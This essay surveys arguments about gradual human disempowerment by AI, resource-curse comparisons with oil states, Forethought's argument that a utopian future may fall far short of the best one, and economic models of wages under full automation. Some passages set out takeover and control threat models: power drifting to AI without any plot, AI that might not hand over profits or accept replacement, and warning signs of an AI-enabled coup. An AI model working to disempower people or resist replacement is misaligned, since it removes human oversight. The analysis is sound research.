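In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that could arise without anyone plotting it. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because these systems needed people to function. Voting, boycotts and strikes give people some deliberate control, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human work and thought may matter more. The effect of that need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

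Businesses serve ordinary people because those people have money to spend, and most of them earn it by working. If AI does the work, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies make what those owners want. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose to competitors that decide faster by leaving decisions to AI. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon, so AI would replace workers sooner.

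Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version relative disempowerment. People may still get richer through investments or government payments, but they direct a shrinking share of a growing economy. In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to afford even necessities.

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and mostly obey the law voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues link this need to the spread of public schooling and political rights. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government that taxed AI companies and used machines for policing would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue while politicians approved AI-drafted laws that few people could understand.

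Culture has depended on people too, because ideas could spread only through them. When a belief ruined the community that held it, the belief tended to disappear as well, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI can write, recommend and pass on ideas without people, so this limit could weaken.

There has already been a small example of culture spreading partly through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became part of later models' training data, and other companies' models would then slip into a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was minor.

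People would normally use one of these systems to correct another. If wages fell, for example, voters could demand a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could make people more vulnerable. Workers have some leverage over a government that needs their taxes. If they instead live on payments funded by taxing AI, they depend on politicians who have less reason to listen to them. AI companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, and a public that relied on AI for news and companionship might see little wrong with the result.

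This argument makes a basic income look fragile, but it doesn't show that one would fail. Many pensioners live largely on government payments, and politicians in democracies are careful not to upset them. But pensioners have working children who expect to retire one day, as well as votes. If nobody worked, people living on a basic income would have only their votes to protect it.

### The comparison with oil states

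In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine look for evidence in countries that already get much of their income without needing most of their people. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), oil is a major cause because it can yield large profits and is the easiest industry to tax. A government funded mainly by oil gains little revenue from better schools.

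Drago and Laine expect AI to create similar incentives, since governments could live on taxes from a few very profitable companies. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need some workers, officials and soldiers. But AI profits may be less dependable, because rivals can build competing models, and much of the gain would then go to customers.

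It is easy to find countries where most people are poor despite great natural wealth. The Democratic Republic of Congo has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway, the best-known exception, invests its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti that found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

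A comment on the LessWrong edition of *The Intelligence Curse* rightly objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that institutions made the difference. Drago and Laine also give a better comparison, from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when autocrats who would rule for decades came to power. In Oman, child mortality fell 94%, from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell 59%, from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty.

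Resource income therefore doesn't determine how people fare, even under an autocrat. The Omani figures also count against a claim in *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, that most citizens of Oman and some other oil states live in abject poverty. The paper's advice to pass AI taxes before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens doesn't depend on that claim.

Eibl and Hertog think autocrats like Oman's built welfare states because a credible threat of revolt made it wise to win people over. AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat, so a ruler with obedient AI might feel no need to build a welfare state.

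Norway's success doesn't depend on fear of revolt, and many rich democracies would start with institutions more like Norway's than Congo's. This is the best reason to think the curse would be milder than Drago and Laine expect. But advanced AI could replace civil servants and soldiers, which oil never did in Norway.

Research described by Princeton University also suggests that a good start may not be enough. In the researchers' model, a resource-rich region ends up with either a diverse economy and strong institutions or neither. Regions that start with more human and social capital are much more likely to do well, but a shock such as a fall in commodity prices can push a healthy region into a dependence on its resource that it may struggle to escape.

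### Can owners and voters keep control?

Davidson's main reply to Kulveit and colleagues, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people will own the AI systems. If the systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If the systems do earn money, people can tax it. Either way, people have money to spend, so they still decide which films and AI companions succeed. Shareholders can vote, citizens can go to court, and anyone with a truthful AI adviser can ask whether a proposed change would leave them powerless. Davidson finds it hard to see how a few dozen political leaders and company heads with such advisers would all gradually lose control without meaning to.

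This reply is much more reassuring for owners than for everyone else. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence while a small number of capital owners, executives and officials kept theirs. He doubts only that everyone would lose influence if the alignment problem were solved, which he guesses is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

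Defenders of the paper answered that someone can hold legal power without real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king now has almost no say in how the government spends them. Property also depends on a state to enforce it, and ordinary people may struggle to buy shares in the companies that matter. At the time of the exchange, most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Wealth doesn't guarantee cultural influence either, since anonymous accounts run by poor people in India and Pakistan often influence political debate in the United States.

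Another participant pointed out that kings lost their power violently. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded after they defied their parliaments, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift. But the participant saw some truth in the comparison. The French court read Voltaire, who was hostile to its power, because few of its supporters were as witty. AI could similarly talk people into giving up power, but people who wanted to keep it could use AI to write equally engaging replies.

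Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows the process, such as political movements and open conflict. As a result, they describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects major disruption even before advanced AI arrives, because people see it coming. This makes a smooth decline less likely. But resistance works best while people are still needed, and the opposition would have to win early because a general strike can't stop an economy that runs without workers.

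Much also depends on how much human control holds a company back. A company that waits for people to approve every major decision may fall behind its rivals. But its owners could let its AI make decisions as quickly as the rivals' AIs do, and keep only the right to the profits and the power to replace the AI. This would hold the company back very little, provided the AI handed over the profits and let the owners replace it. Ownership should therefore survive competition much more easily than close supervision would.

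Important work could drift away from what people want well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, this drift could happen even while people still take part in the work.

### Does gradual disempowerment break the assumption?

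Whether advanced AI is good or bad under human control depends on which people still have power. Suppose a few hundred owners and officials give orders that AI carries out, while everyone else lives on payments they can't influence. Humans are still in control of AI, but most people have lost control of their societies. This outcome is bad, and it resembles the result of a coup even though nobody planned one.

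If even the owners and officials only approve what AI proposes, and could not change course if they tried, then no human is in control, though this is still not a takeover in Carlsmith's sense. The assumption that humans stay in control therefore excludes this version of gradual disempowerment. If Davidson's guess about the odds is right, the version it still allows is more likely.

It may be hard to tell whether humans are still in control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. By that standard, a president who has followed AI advice every day for ten years is still in command if she could reject it tomorrow and have her own decision carried out, though people might not know whether she could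 until she tries.

On this view, most people would have little power, but how badly they would live is less clear. A commenter on *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* expects most people to enjoy material abundance through something like a basic income, because it would cost the people in charge almost nothing. But most people would have no say over how humanity used the rest of the universe. If world output rose tenfold, everything people consume today would take less than a tenth of it. Most people could then be richer than they are now and still depend on the goodwill of rulers they couldn't remove. They would be worse off than in a future where they had the same income and kept their political power.

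### What people could observe early

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while mining supplies about a third in Congo. A large rise in the share from AI companies would show that a government needed its workers less for revenue. But the shares for Norway and Congo are nearly the same, so this measure can't show whether citizens are suffering.

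Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, how much popular content it produces, and how complex laws become. Most of these numbers could also rise in a good future, simply because AI was useful. It would be more informative to track what happens when people disagree with AI or with the companies that make it. Researchers could record how often ministers and company boards overrule AI advice, and whether their decisions take effect. They could also check whether voters can still force a government to drop a policy that AI companies want.

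Preparations for a coup would be harder to see, because plotters would hide them. Still, there would be some warning signs, such as an army that relies on a single AI supplier, a command system that lets one person direct a large share of the army's autonomous weapons, or a company that lets only a few executives use its strongest models. Legislators could ask about all of these before AI was capable enough to help anyone seize power.

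## The view that the future would be good but far below what is possible

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think the future could be worth only a small fraction of what people could have achieved, even if nobody uses AI to seize power and most people keep their incomes and political influence. People might live without war, poverty or disease and still miss most of the value within their reach, perhaps without ever noticing.

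### A wonderful world that might fall short

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) makes this case using an attractive imagined future called common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live on Earth or beyond. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure how far this world falls short on a scale where near-term extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future, one that is better than about 99.99% of the ways things could go, has a value of 1. They define the values in between by comparison with gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.1 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. A "mostly great" future is worth more than 0.5, and a "eutopia" more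 than 0.9.

On this definition, anyone who values common-sense utopia at 0.05 must think it worse than a gamble with a 6% chance of the best future and a 94% chance of extinction. This is hard to accept, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), an online summary of their argument, that their intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia, even over a 10% chance of the best future. Because they conclude that these intuitions are wrong, they need strong arguments.

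### Moral failures that people overlook

Their first argument is historical. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. Often even the victims did not see that these practices were wrong.

Forethought argues that we are probably making comparable mistakes, since most moral outlooks imply that something is going terribly wrong today. Someone who cares equally about people everywhere would point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, while an opponent of abortion would point to the more than 70 million abortions a year. These outlooks conflict, so they can't all be right, but if any one of them is, our society has lost much of its potential value.

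Wealth would end some of these failures, such as deaths from preventable disease, but it would not settle how people should use it. On many such questions, every choice would be a serious mistake on some reasonable view. For example, creating vast numbers of minds in constant bliss might be ideal if only conscious experience matters, but nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge also matter. A small population of very happy people could be close to ideal on one theory of population ethics and a huge waste on another.

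History is good evidence that societies have moral blind spots, but weaker evidence that a blind spot would remove most of the value of a rich and free society. How much value it would remove depends on how the different parts of a good future combine.

### Value as a product of many factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the parts may multiply. Suppose that the value of the future depends on five factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety, the treatment of digital minds and the size of the population, each with a score from 0 to 1:

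V = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × f₅

If all five factors score 0.6, the future is worth 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. If four factors score 1 and the fifth scores 0.1, it is worth 0.1. Five equal factors would each have to score above 0.87 for the future to be worth more than 0.5.

Forethought also considers the case where each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The average value is then (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others is worth only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them is worth about 0.48. The average future therefore has about 6.5% of the value of that 99.9th-percentile future.

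The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors multiply. If five scores of 0.6 were averaged instead, the future would be worth 0.6. Multiplication seems right in extreme cases, since a universe full of happy but identical clones seems to lack something that more happiness could not replace. It seems less convincing when a flaw is mild. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the future to a person who has everything except good mental health. Severe depression can ruin an otherwise fortunate life, but a slight lack of variety in common-sense utopia seems unlikely to do comparable damage.

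The average value also depends on whether the factors are independent. A society that handles one moral question well will probably handle others well, for instance because it listens to critics. If all five factors always had the same score, the average value would rise from 1/32 to 1/6, even though each factor's average score would stay the same.

### Fussy and easygoing views

The product model is only an illustration, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare families of moral views. They call a view *fussy* if only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great on that view, and *easygoing* if a wide range would be.

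An *unbounded* view sets no upper limit on how good the world can be. On the most plausible kind, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Humanity might eventually reach 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, people would also have to use the galaxies in nearly the best way, which might be far better than almost all others. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though this is only weak evidence about what minds very different from ours could experience.

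A *bounded* view sets an upper limit on value. Whether this makes a mostly great future easy to reach depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, then humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in a straight line with resources, so twice the resources would still produce about twice the value.

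The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. In that case the way one combines good and bad things becomes important. Here is a simple example. Let x be the number of star systems that each contain a common-sense utopia, and let their total value be

f(x) = x / (1 + x)

One utopia is worth 1/2, and 10²² of them, roughly one for every star humanity could reach, are worth almost 1. Suppose a single star system is as bad as a utopia is good. If one scores the good and the bad separately, that system subtracts 1/2, and the future is no longer mostly great. If nine systems are that bad, the total falls to about 0.1. But if one subtracts the bad systems from the good ones before applying the formula, the total stays very close to 1.

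| Kind of view | What a mostly great future requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No upper limit, value proportional to resources | Most reachable galaxies, used in nearly the best way | Fussy |
| Upper limit on the value of the whole universe | Much the same | Fussy |
| Low limit on humanity's contribution, good and bad scored separately | Almost no suffering anywhere | Fussy |
| Low limit on humanity's contribution, bad subtracted from good first | Clearly more good than bad, on a moderate scale | Easygoing |

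The easygoing view implies that if the misery in a million galaxies exactly cancelled out the happiness in others, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Forethought considers the view implausible partly for this reason.

But every view in the table has strange implications, and the fact that three of the four are fussy does not make it 75% likely that the correct view is fussy. Suppose someone gives equal probability to one unbounded view and two bounded views, and common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded view. Its average score is 0.53, so it counts as mostly great.

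MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this way of averaging because it treats the best feasible future as equally important on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who averaged this way would then have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in ordinary choices, which seems absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer methods that give unbounded views more influence, but acknowledge that plausible methods lead to different conclusions about which choices are best.

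MacAskill also has doubts about unbounded views. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), he objects that on most existing theories, the best use of resources would be to copy the most efficient kind of happy life as many times as possible. He proposes that an additional experience adds less value when many similar ones already exist. This would favour a varied civilisation over one of identical digital minds. Common-sense utopia would probably still not be close to ideal, because each kind of experience would cover only a tiny part of the range of possible good experiences.

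### Would people come to aim at the best future?

People can still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) therefore asks whether most people with power would work out what makes a future good and then try to bring such a future about.

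The wide agreement among people today is one reason for hope, but it may not last. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly, someone who wants pure bliss and someone who wants achievement may find they have little in common. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

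Past moral progress also gives less reason for optimism than it seems to. We judge earlier societies by modern values, so history would look like progress almost regardless of how values had changed. Much real progress came from oppressed people campaigning for themselves, which some victims of future societies may be unable to do.

AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but only if people wanted that advice. Politicians today tend to pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. The behaviour of billionaires suggests that greater wealth would not make people more generous, even though someone who already has everything can only spend more on others. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. In a much richer world, some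 people might still want more for themselves, such as a collection of galaxies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add a more general argument. If objective moral truths exist, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't care to act on them. If no such truths exist, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same answer. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree about which pleasures are best.

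The second half of this argument is less worrying than it seems. Without objective truths, a future can fall short only by somebody's own standards, and those may be modest, as Moorhouse grants in an online Q&A, the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. A person might coherently want their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing repugnant. They could reasonably expect a great future even if nobody else came to share their values.

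### Could they trade their way to it?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think compromise is the most likely route to a near-best future. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants to fill other galaxies with as many happy beings as possible. Both groups can get nearly everything they want. Advanced AI could find such bargains and make them enforceable.

Trade works less well between groups that both want as much of the universe as possible, because every galaxy one group gains is a loss to the other. Trade also creates opportunities for extortion. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to torture large numbers of them unless animal lovers hand over resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value. A majority could also ban whatever a minority values most.

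Concentrated power would be another obstacle, even if the ruler were no worse than anyone else. Suppose 10% of people hold the best values. If power is widely spread, they can bargain for much of what they want. If a single ruler is picked at random, there is a 90% chance that the ruler doesn't share those values and the people who do have nothing to trade. MacAskill accepted a similar argument in the discussion of *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025).

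In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised his estimate to about 10% because of the possibility of convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. Further thought changed the estimate roughly tenfold without any new data about the future, so it could easily change that much again. The estimate also excludes the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

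### Animals and digital minds

Humans could stay in control and still treat other beings badly. They already have almost complete control over farm animals, and slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Forethought thinks the suffering on farms may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

Advanced AI might help people produce meat without animals, and most people would be glad to do without factory farms if they could. The utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, therefore worries more about wild animals. Many of them die young from hunger, disease or predators, but most people like wild nature as it is. A civilisation that spread nature to other planets could spread this suffering too.

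Digital minds could be a still larger problem. Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious. If some can, they might eventually far outnumber people, and owners could copy, alter or delete them like any other software. Even minds that didn't suffer might have much worse lives than they could have had. Designers could make them enjoy serving people and never complain, even if the arrangement were wrong.

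Full political rights would create the opposite problem. Digital minds could multiply much faster than people, and if each had a vote, they would soon be the majority. Forethought notes that this would be disastrous on views that give special importance to human values. It would also end human control, so the assumption that humans stay in control rules it out. As long as humans have the final say, digital minds depend on human goodwill, much as most people would depend on the goodwill of a few owners in the previous section's pessimistic view.

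Trade could protect digital minds to some extent. If treating them well cost very little, a minority who cared about them could pay everyone else to do it. But this works only if that minority has something to offer and people recognise which systems have interests.

### Futures worse than nothing

A product of positive factors can never fall below zero, so the model cannot represent a future worse than extinction. Allowing negative factors doesn't fix this, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. One would have to subtract the bad things separately.

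MacAskill of Forethought, who is uncertain which moral view is right, would give suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. One miserable digital mind would then cancel out 4 to 10 people who are as happy as it is miserable. A future with 100 billion of these happy people would be worse than nothing if it also contained more than 10 to 25 billion of these miserable minds, depending on the weight used.

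In the discussion thread, Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, and that they don't consider such futures very unlikely. Limiting the essay this way is fair, but it makes the 5–10% estimate incomplete. If all other futures averaged 5% of the value of the best one, a 5% chance of a future as bad as the best one is good would be enough to cancel that value.

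### Good compared with today, poor compared with the best

The numbers can make a wonderful world sound worthless, as Moorhouse also acknowledges. If the best feasible future is 100,000 times as good as common-sense utopia, the utopia scores only 0.00001, even though its people would be happy and free and it could contain far more good than humanity has achieved so far.

MacAskill and Moorhouse can therefore share Amodei's hopes for advanced AI and still expect people to lose more than 90% of the possible value. That loss matters more for deciding what to improve than for deciding whether to welcome such a future.

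Counting animals and digital minds makes even the comparison with today less certain. A future without factory farms would be a bigger improvement than it would seem from human incomes and lifespans alone. But a future in which miserable digital minds did the work that kept people rich could be worse than the present.

### Can anyone do much about it?

A reader of the LessWrong version of the summary, *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, doubted that these questions matter in practice yet. The reader would work on aligning AI and keeping it in decent hands whatever the answers were, and leave the philosophy for later. The reply was that the work is exploratory and that nobody yet knows how much people can do about the problem.

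The researcher Carl Shulman raised a more specific objection in the discussion of the earlier summary. He argued that if the future's value is a product of many factors, people who fix one will still get many others wrong. With 100 factors each at 0.6, perfecting one leaves the total indistinguishable from zero. Shulman concluded that the most valuable work is to protect worlds where things would otherwise go right, for example by preventing a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill answered that much depends on the number of factors. With five factors each at 0.6, perfecting one raises the total from 0.08 to 0.13, and some efforts might improve several at once.

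The writer Michael Dickens doubts that research can solve such problems in time. AI welfare, the treatment of animals and moral error in general raise philosophical questions, some of which resemble questions that philosophers have made little progress on in 300 years. If advanced AI arrives within a decade, Dickens expects researchers to solve at most one of the major problems. A mistake on any of them could be catastrophic. Even if researchers had an independent 50% chance of solving each of five problems, they would have only a 3% chance of solving them all.

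Dickens leans towards pausing AI development but has serious doubts about whether a pause is achievable or would help, since most people care little about these problems. A participant in the discussion thread replied to a similar proposal by suggesting that a pause would be perhaps ten times as useful later, once AI could do much of the thinking. Dickens fears that AI will become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy. Developers can't grade answers in ethics the way a computer can check a mathematical proof.

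MacAskill's alternative, which Forethought calls *viatopia*, is a state of society from which people could find their own way to a near-best future. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions carefully while keeping many possible futures open. Pursuing viatopia would require less of researchers because they would not have to settle population ethics first. They would only have to help prevent anyone from settling it permanently by accident.

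Forethought thinks that if AI makes industry grow explosively, people could begin to settle other star systems within years or decades, and the first claims could cover almost everything humanity will ever reach. Before the first ships leave, governments would need at least temporary rules about who may claim what.

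## What economic models predict for wages when machines can do all work

If machines could do every job, economic models predict that wages would rise, stay flat or collapse, depending on a few assumptions that are easy to miss. Many people assume that wages would fall, but that happens in only some of the models.

### Why past automation raised wages

Suppose a builder needs 10 hours to dig the foundations of a house and 10 hours to lay its bricks. With a digging machine, the builder can lay bricks for all 20 hours and finish two houses instead of one. An hour of bricklaying is now worth more, so the builder's pay can rise if the machine is cheap and people want the extra houses.

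Economists call this the productivity effect. It competes with a displacement effect, in which people who used to dig for a living look for other work and push down pay there. In the long run the productivity effect has usually been stronger, though in Britain it took decades to raise workers' pay. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* notes that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation.

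Past automation raised wages mainly because machines made workers' remaining tasks more valuable. Full automation, in which machines can do every task that people are paid to do, would remove that effect. For example, if machines take over bricklaying as well as a builder's other tasks, the builder has no task left for them to make more valuable.

### A race between automation and capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them, from tasks that need very little, such as adding up numbers, to tasks that need a lot, such as walking over rough ground. In the model, machines gradually become able to do harder tasks. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one helps little without more of the others.

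In this model, wages depend on the share of tasks that machines can do, Φ, and on the amount of capital per worker, K, which includes computers, robots and factories. If the tasks are moderately complementary (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), output per worker Y and the wage w are

Y = 1 / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²] and w = Y² · (1 − Φ)²

until Φ reaches K/(1 + K). After that, workers and machines do some of the same tasks side by side, and an extra worker adds only as much as an extra unit of capital. The table shows what happens with 10 units of capital per worker. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, as opposed to owners of capital.

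| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage rises almost fivefold and then falls back to where it started. Most of the fall happens before machines can do everything.

The table holds capital fixed, but a richer society can build more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks scarce again. Wages can rise for ever if there are always harder tasks and capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. They collapse if automation gets too far ahead of capital. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the brain's limited computing power suggests, machines will eventually be able to do all of them, and wages will collapse however much society saves.

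In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, full automation takes 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete, while output later grows by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, too late for many older workers.

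Nobody knows whether such a tail exists. *Data-Driven Automation*, a 2026 paper, suggests that people's own work may shrink it. In the model, people move into tasks for which AI has little training data, and their work produces the data that AI needs to take over those tasks. Wages can then stagnate in the long run even though the tasks complement each other.

People could also decide to keep some jobs for themselves. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If humans keep the final say, at least a few such jobs will remain. With enough of them, wages could keep growing even when machines could do everything. A government could go further and slow automation to the pace that maximises wage growth. In the simulation, this reduces output only a little at first, but eventually the economy loses almost all the output it could have had. By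 then it would be far cheaper to automate and pay people an income.

### What a worker is worth in computing power

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, models a world with AGI in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). The paper defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing. The model assumes that computing power grows without limit, and it distinguishes two kinds of work.

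*Bottleneck work* is essential for growth. If its supply doesn't keep increasing, its price rises without limit as the economy grows. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. *Supplementary work* is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Examples might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

Restrepo proves that machines eventually do all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people produced energy, computers would make more and more of everything else while the energy supply stayed the same, so it would become profitable to move some of the computing into energy production. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because the computing is more useful elsewhere.

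In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work and all workers are alike, output eventually becomes

Y = A · (Q + c · H)

Once machines can do all work, people and computers no longer multiply each other's output, and their contributions add up instead. An extra hour of human work adds A · c to output, where c is the computing needed to replace that hour and A is the output from one unit of computing. The hourly wage is therefore A · c, and building more computers no longer raises it. The labour share is cH / (Q + cH), where H is the number of hours people work and Q is the amount of computing. It is 50% when computers do as much work as people and 1% when they do 99 times as much, although the wage is the same in both cases. As computing grows, the labour share tends to zero.

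That point could be a long way off if AI needs as much computing as a brain. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations per second. Restrepo uses a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. The 2025 capacity would therefore have matched between 10,000 and 10 million people, and matching eight billion would take another 10 to 20 doublings. AI needs far less computing than a brain for some tasks, such as arithmetic, but it may need far more for physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* argues that people might therefore keep essential physical jobs for a long time, which would keep the labour share above zero.

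Fortune reported Restrepo's theory under the headline *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Restrepo raises that outcome only as a possibility, and it is less comforting than it sounds, because people would keep those jobs by doing them for less than the computing would cost.

### The ceiling on pay

The idea that the cost of replacing a worker limits the worker's pay applies well before full automation. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, writes the limit as

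wage ≤ λ · k · r

Here r is the price of renting a computer chip for an hour, k is the number of chip-hours AI uses in an hour of work, and λ is the number of AI hours that match one human hour. Zhu sets r at $2, based on 2024 and 2025 prices. If k and λ are both 1, replacing an hour of human work costs $2, and no employer who can use the AI will pay a person more than that. If replacing the hour takes 100 chip-hours, it costs $200, and a person could still earn $150 for the same work.

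The cost of having AI do a job is only a ceiling on the worker's wage. If many other people will do the same job for $20, the worker will earn about $20 even if the AI costs $200. The ceiling applies only to work that AI can do as well as a person, and a worker whose job includes other tasks can move to those.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that models of advanced AI often leave out the cost of checking its work. If the chips for an hour of AI work cost $2, and someone who earns $60 an hour has to spend 10 minutes checking that work, the cost of replacing a worker rises from $2 to $12 an hour. Some of the checking cost would remain as long as people insisted on understanding important decisions before approving them.

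Today's chip prices are a poor guide to wages under full automation. If $2 of computing could do $50 worth of work, firms would compete to rent chips, and the price would rise until manufacturers had built many more. Workers' living standards also depend on what their wages can buy. If AI lowered the prices of food and housing as quickly as the price of computing, a worker whose pay fell in dollars might be no poorer.

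### What Restrepo proves about wages

Restrepo compares the world with AGI to an economy in which computers do no work at all. At every later date, the total wages of all workers are at least as high as they were in that economy. The result assumes that:

- the workforce keeps the same size and skills
- markets are competitive, so workers earn what they add to output
- returns to scale are constant, so a tenth of the workers and computers can produce a tenth of the output
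- labour and computing are the only scarce inputs

To see why, imagine 1% of workers, with a typical mix of skills, move to a zone without AI and work as people did before. With constant returns, they produce 1% of the old output, which equals 1% of the old total wages. The rest of the economy loses what these workers were adding, which equals 1% of the new total wages. A competitive economy already arranges work in the most productive way, so the move can't increase total output. New wages must therefore be at least as high as old wages.

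The theorem is about total wages, so individual workers can still lose a great deal. If a breakthrough in algorithms lets machines take over the last task that only a certain group could do, that group's wage drops at once. If a shortage of computing limits automation instead, Restrepo finds that wages change gradually and total wages keep rising.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their published comment on the paper, think it much less certain that workers would benefit. One reason is that people today live in a partly automated economy, not one without computers. In the table from Korinek and Suh's model, the wage under full automation is 1.0, the same as with no automation, so Restrepo's theorem holds. But someone who started from the peak of 4.7, under partial automation, would lose nearly 80%. The two models therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

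Thompson and colleagues also doubt that returns to scale are constant, because rare minerals and other resources could limit growth. If such resources are scarce, Restrepo's argument guarantees only that the sum of wages and income from those resources rises. Wages could still fall while landowners gain.

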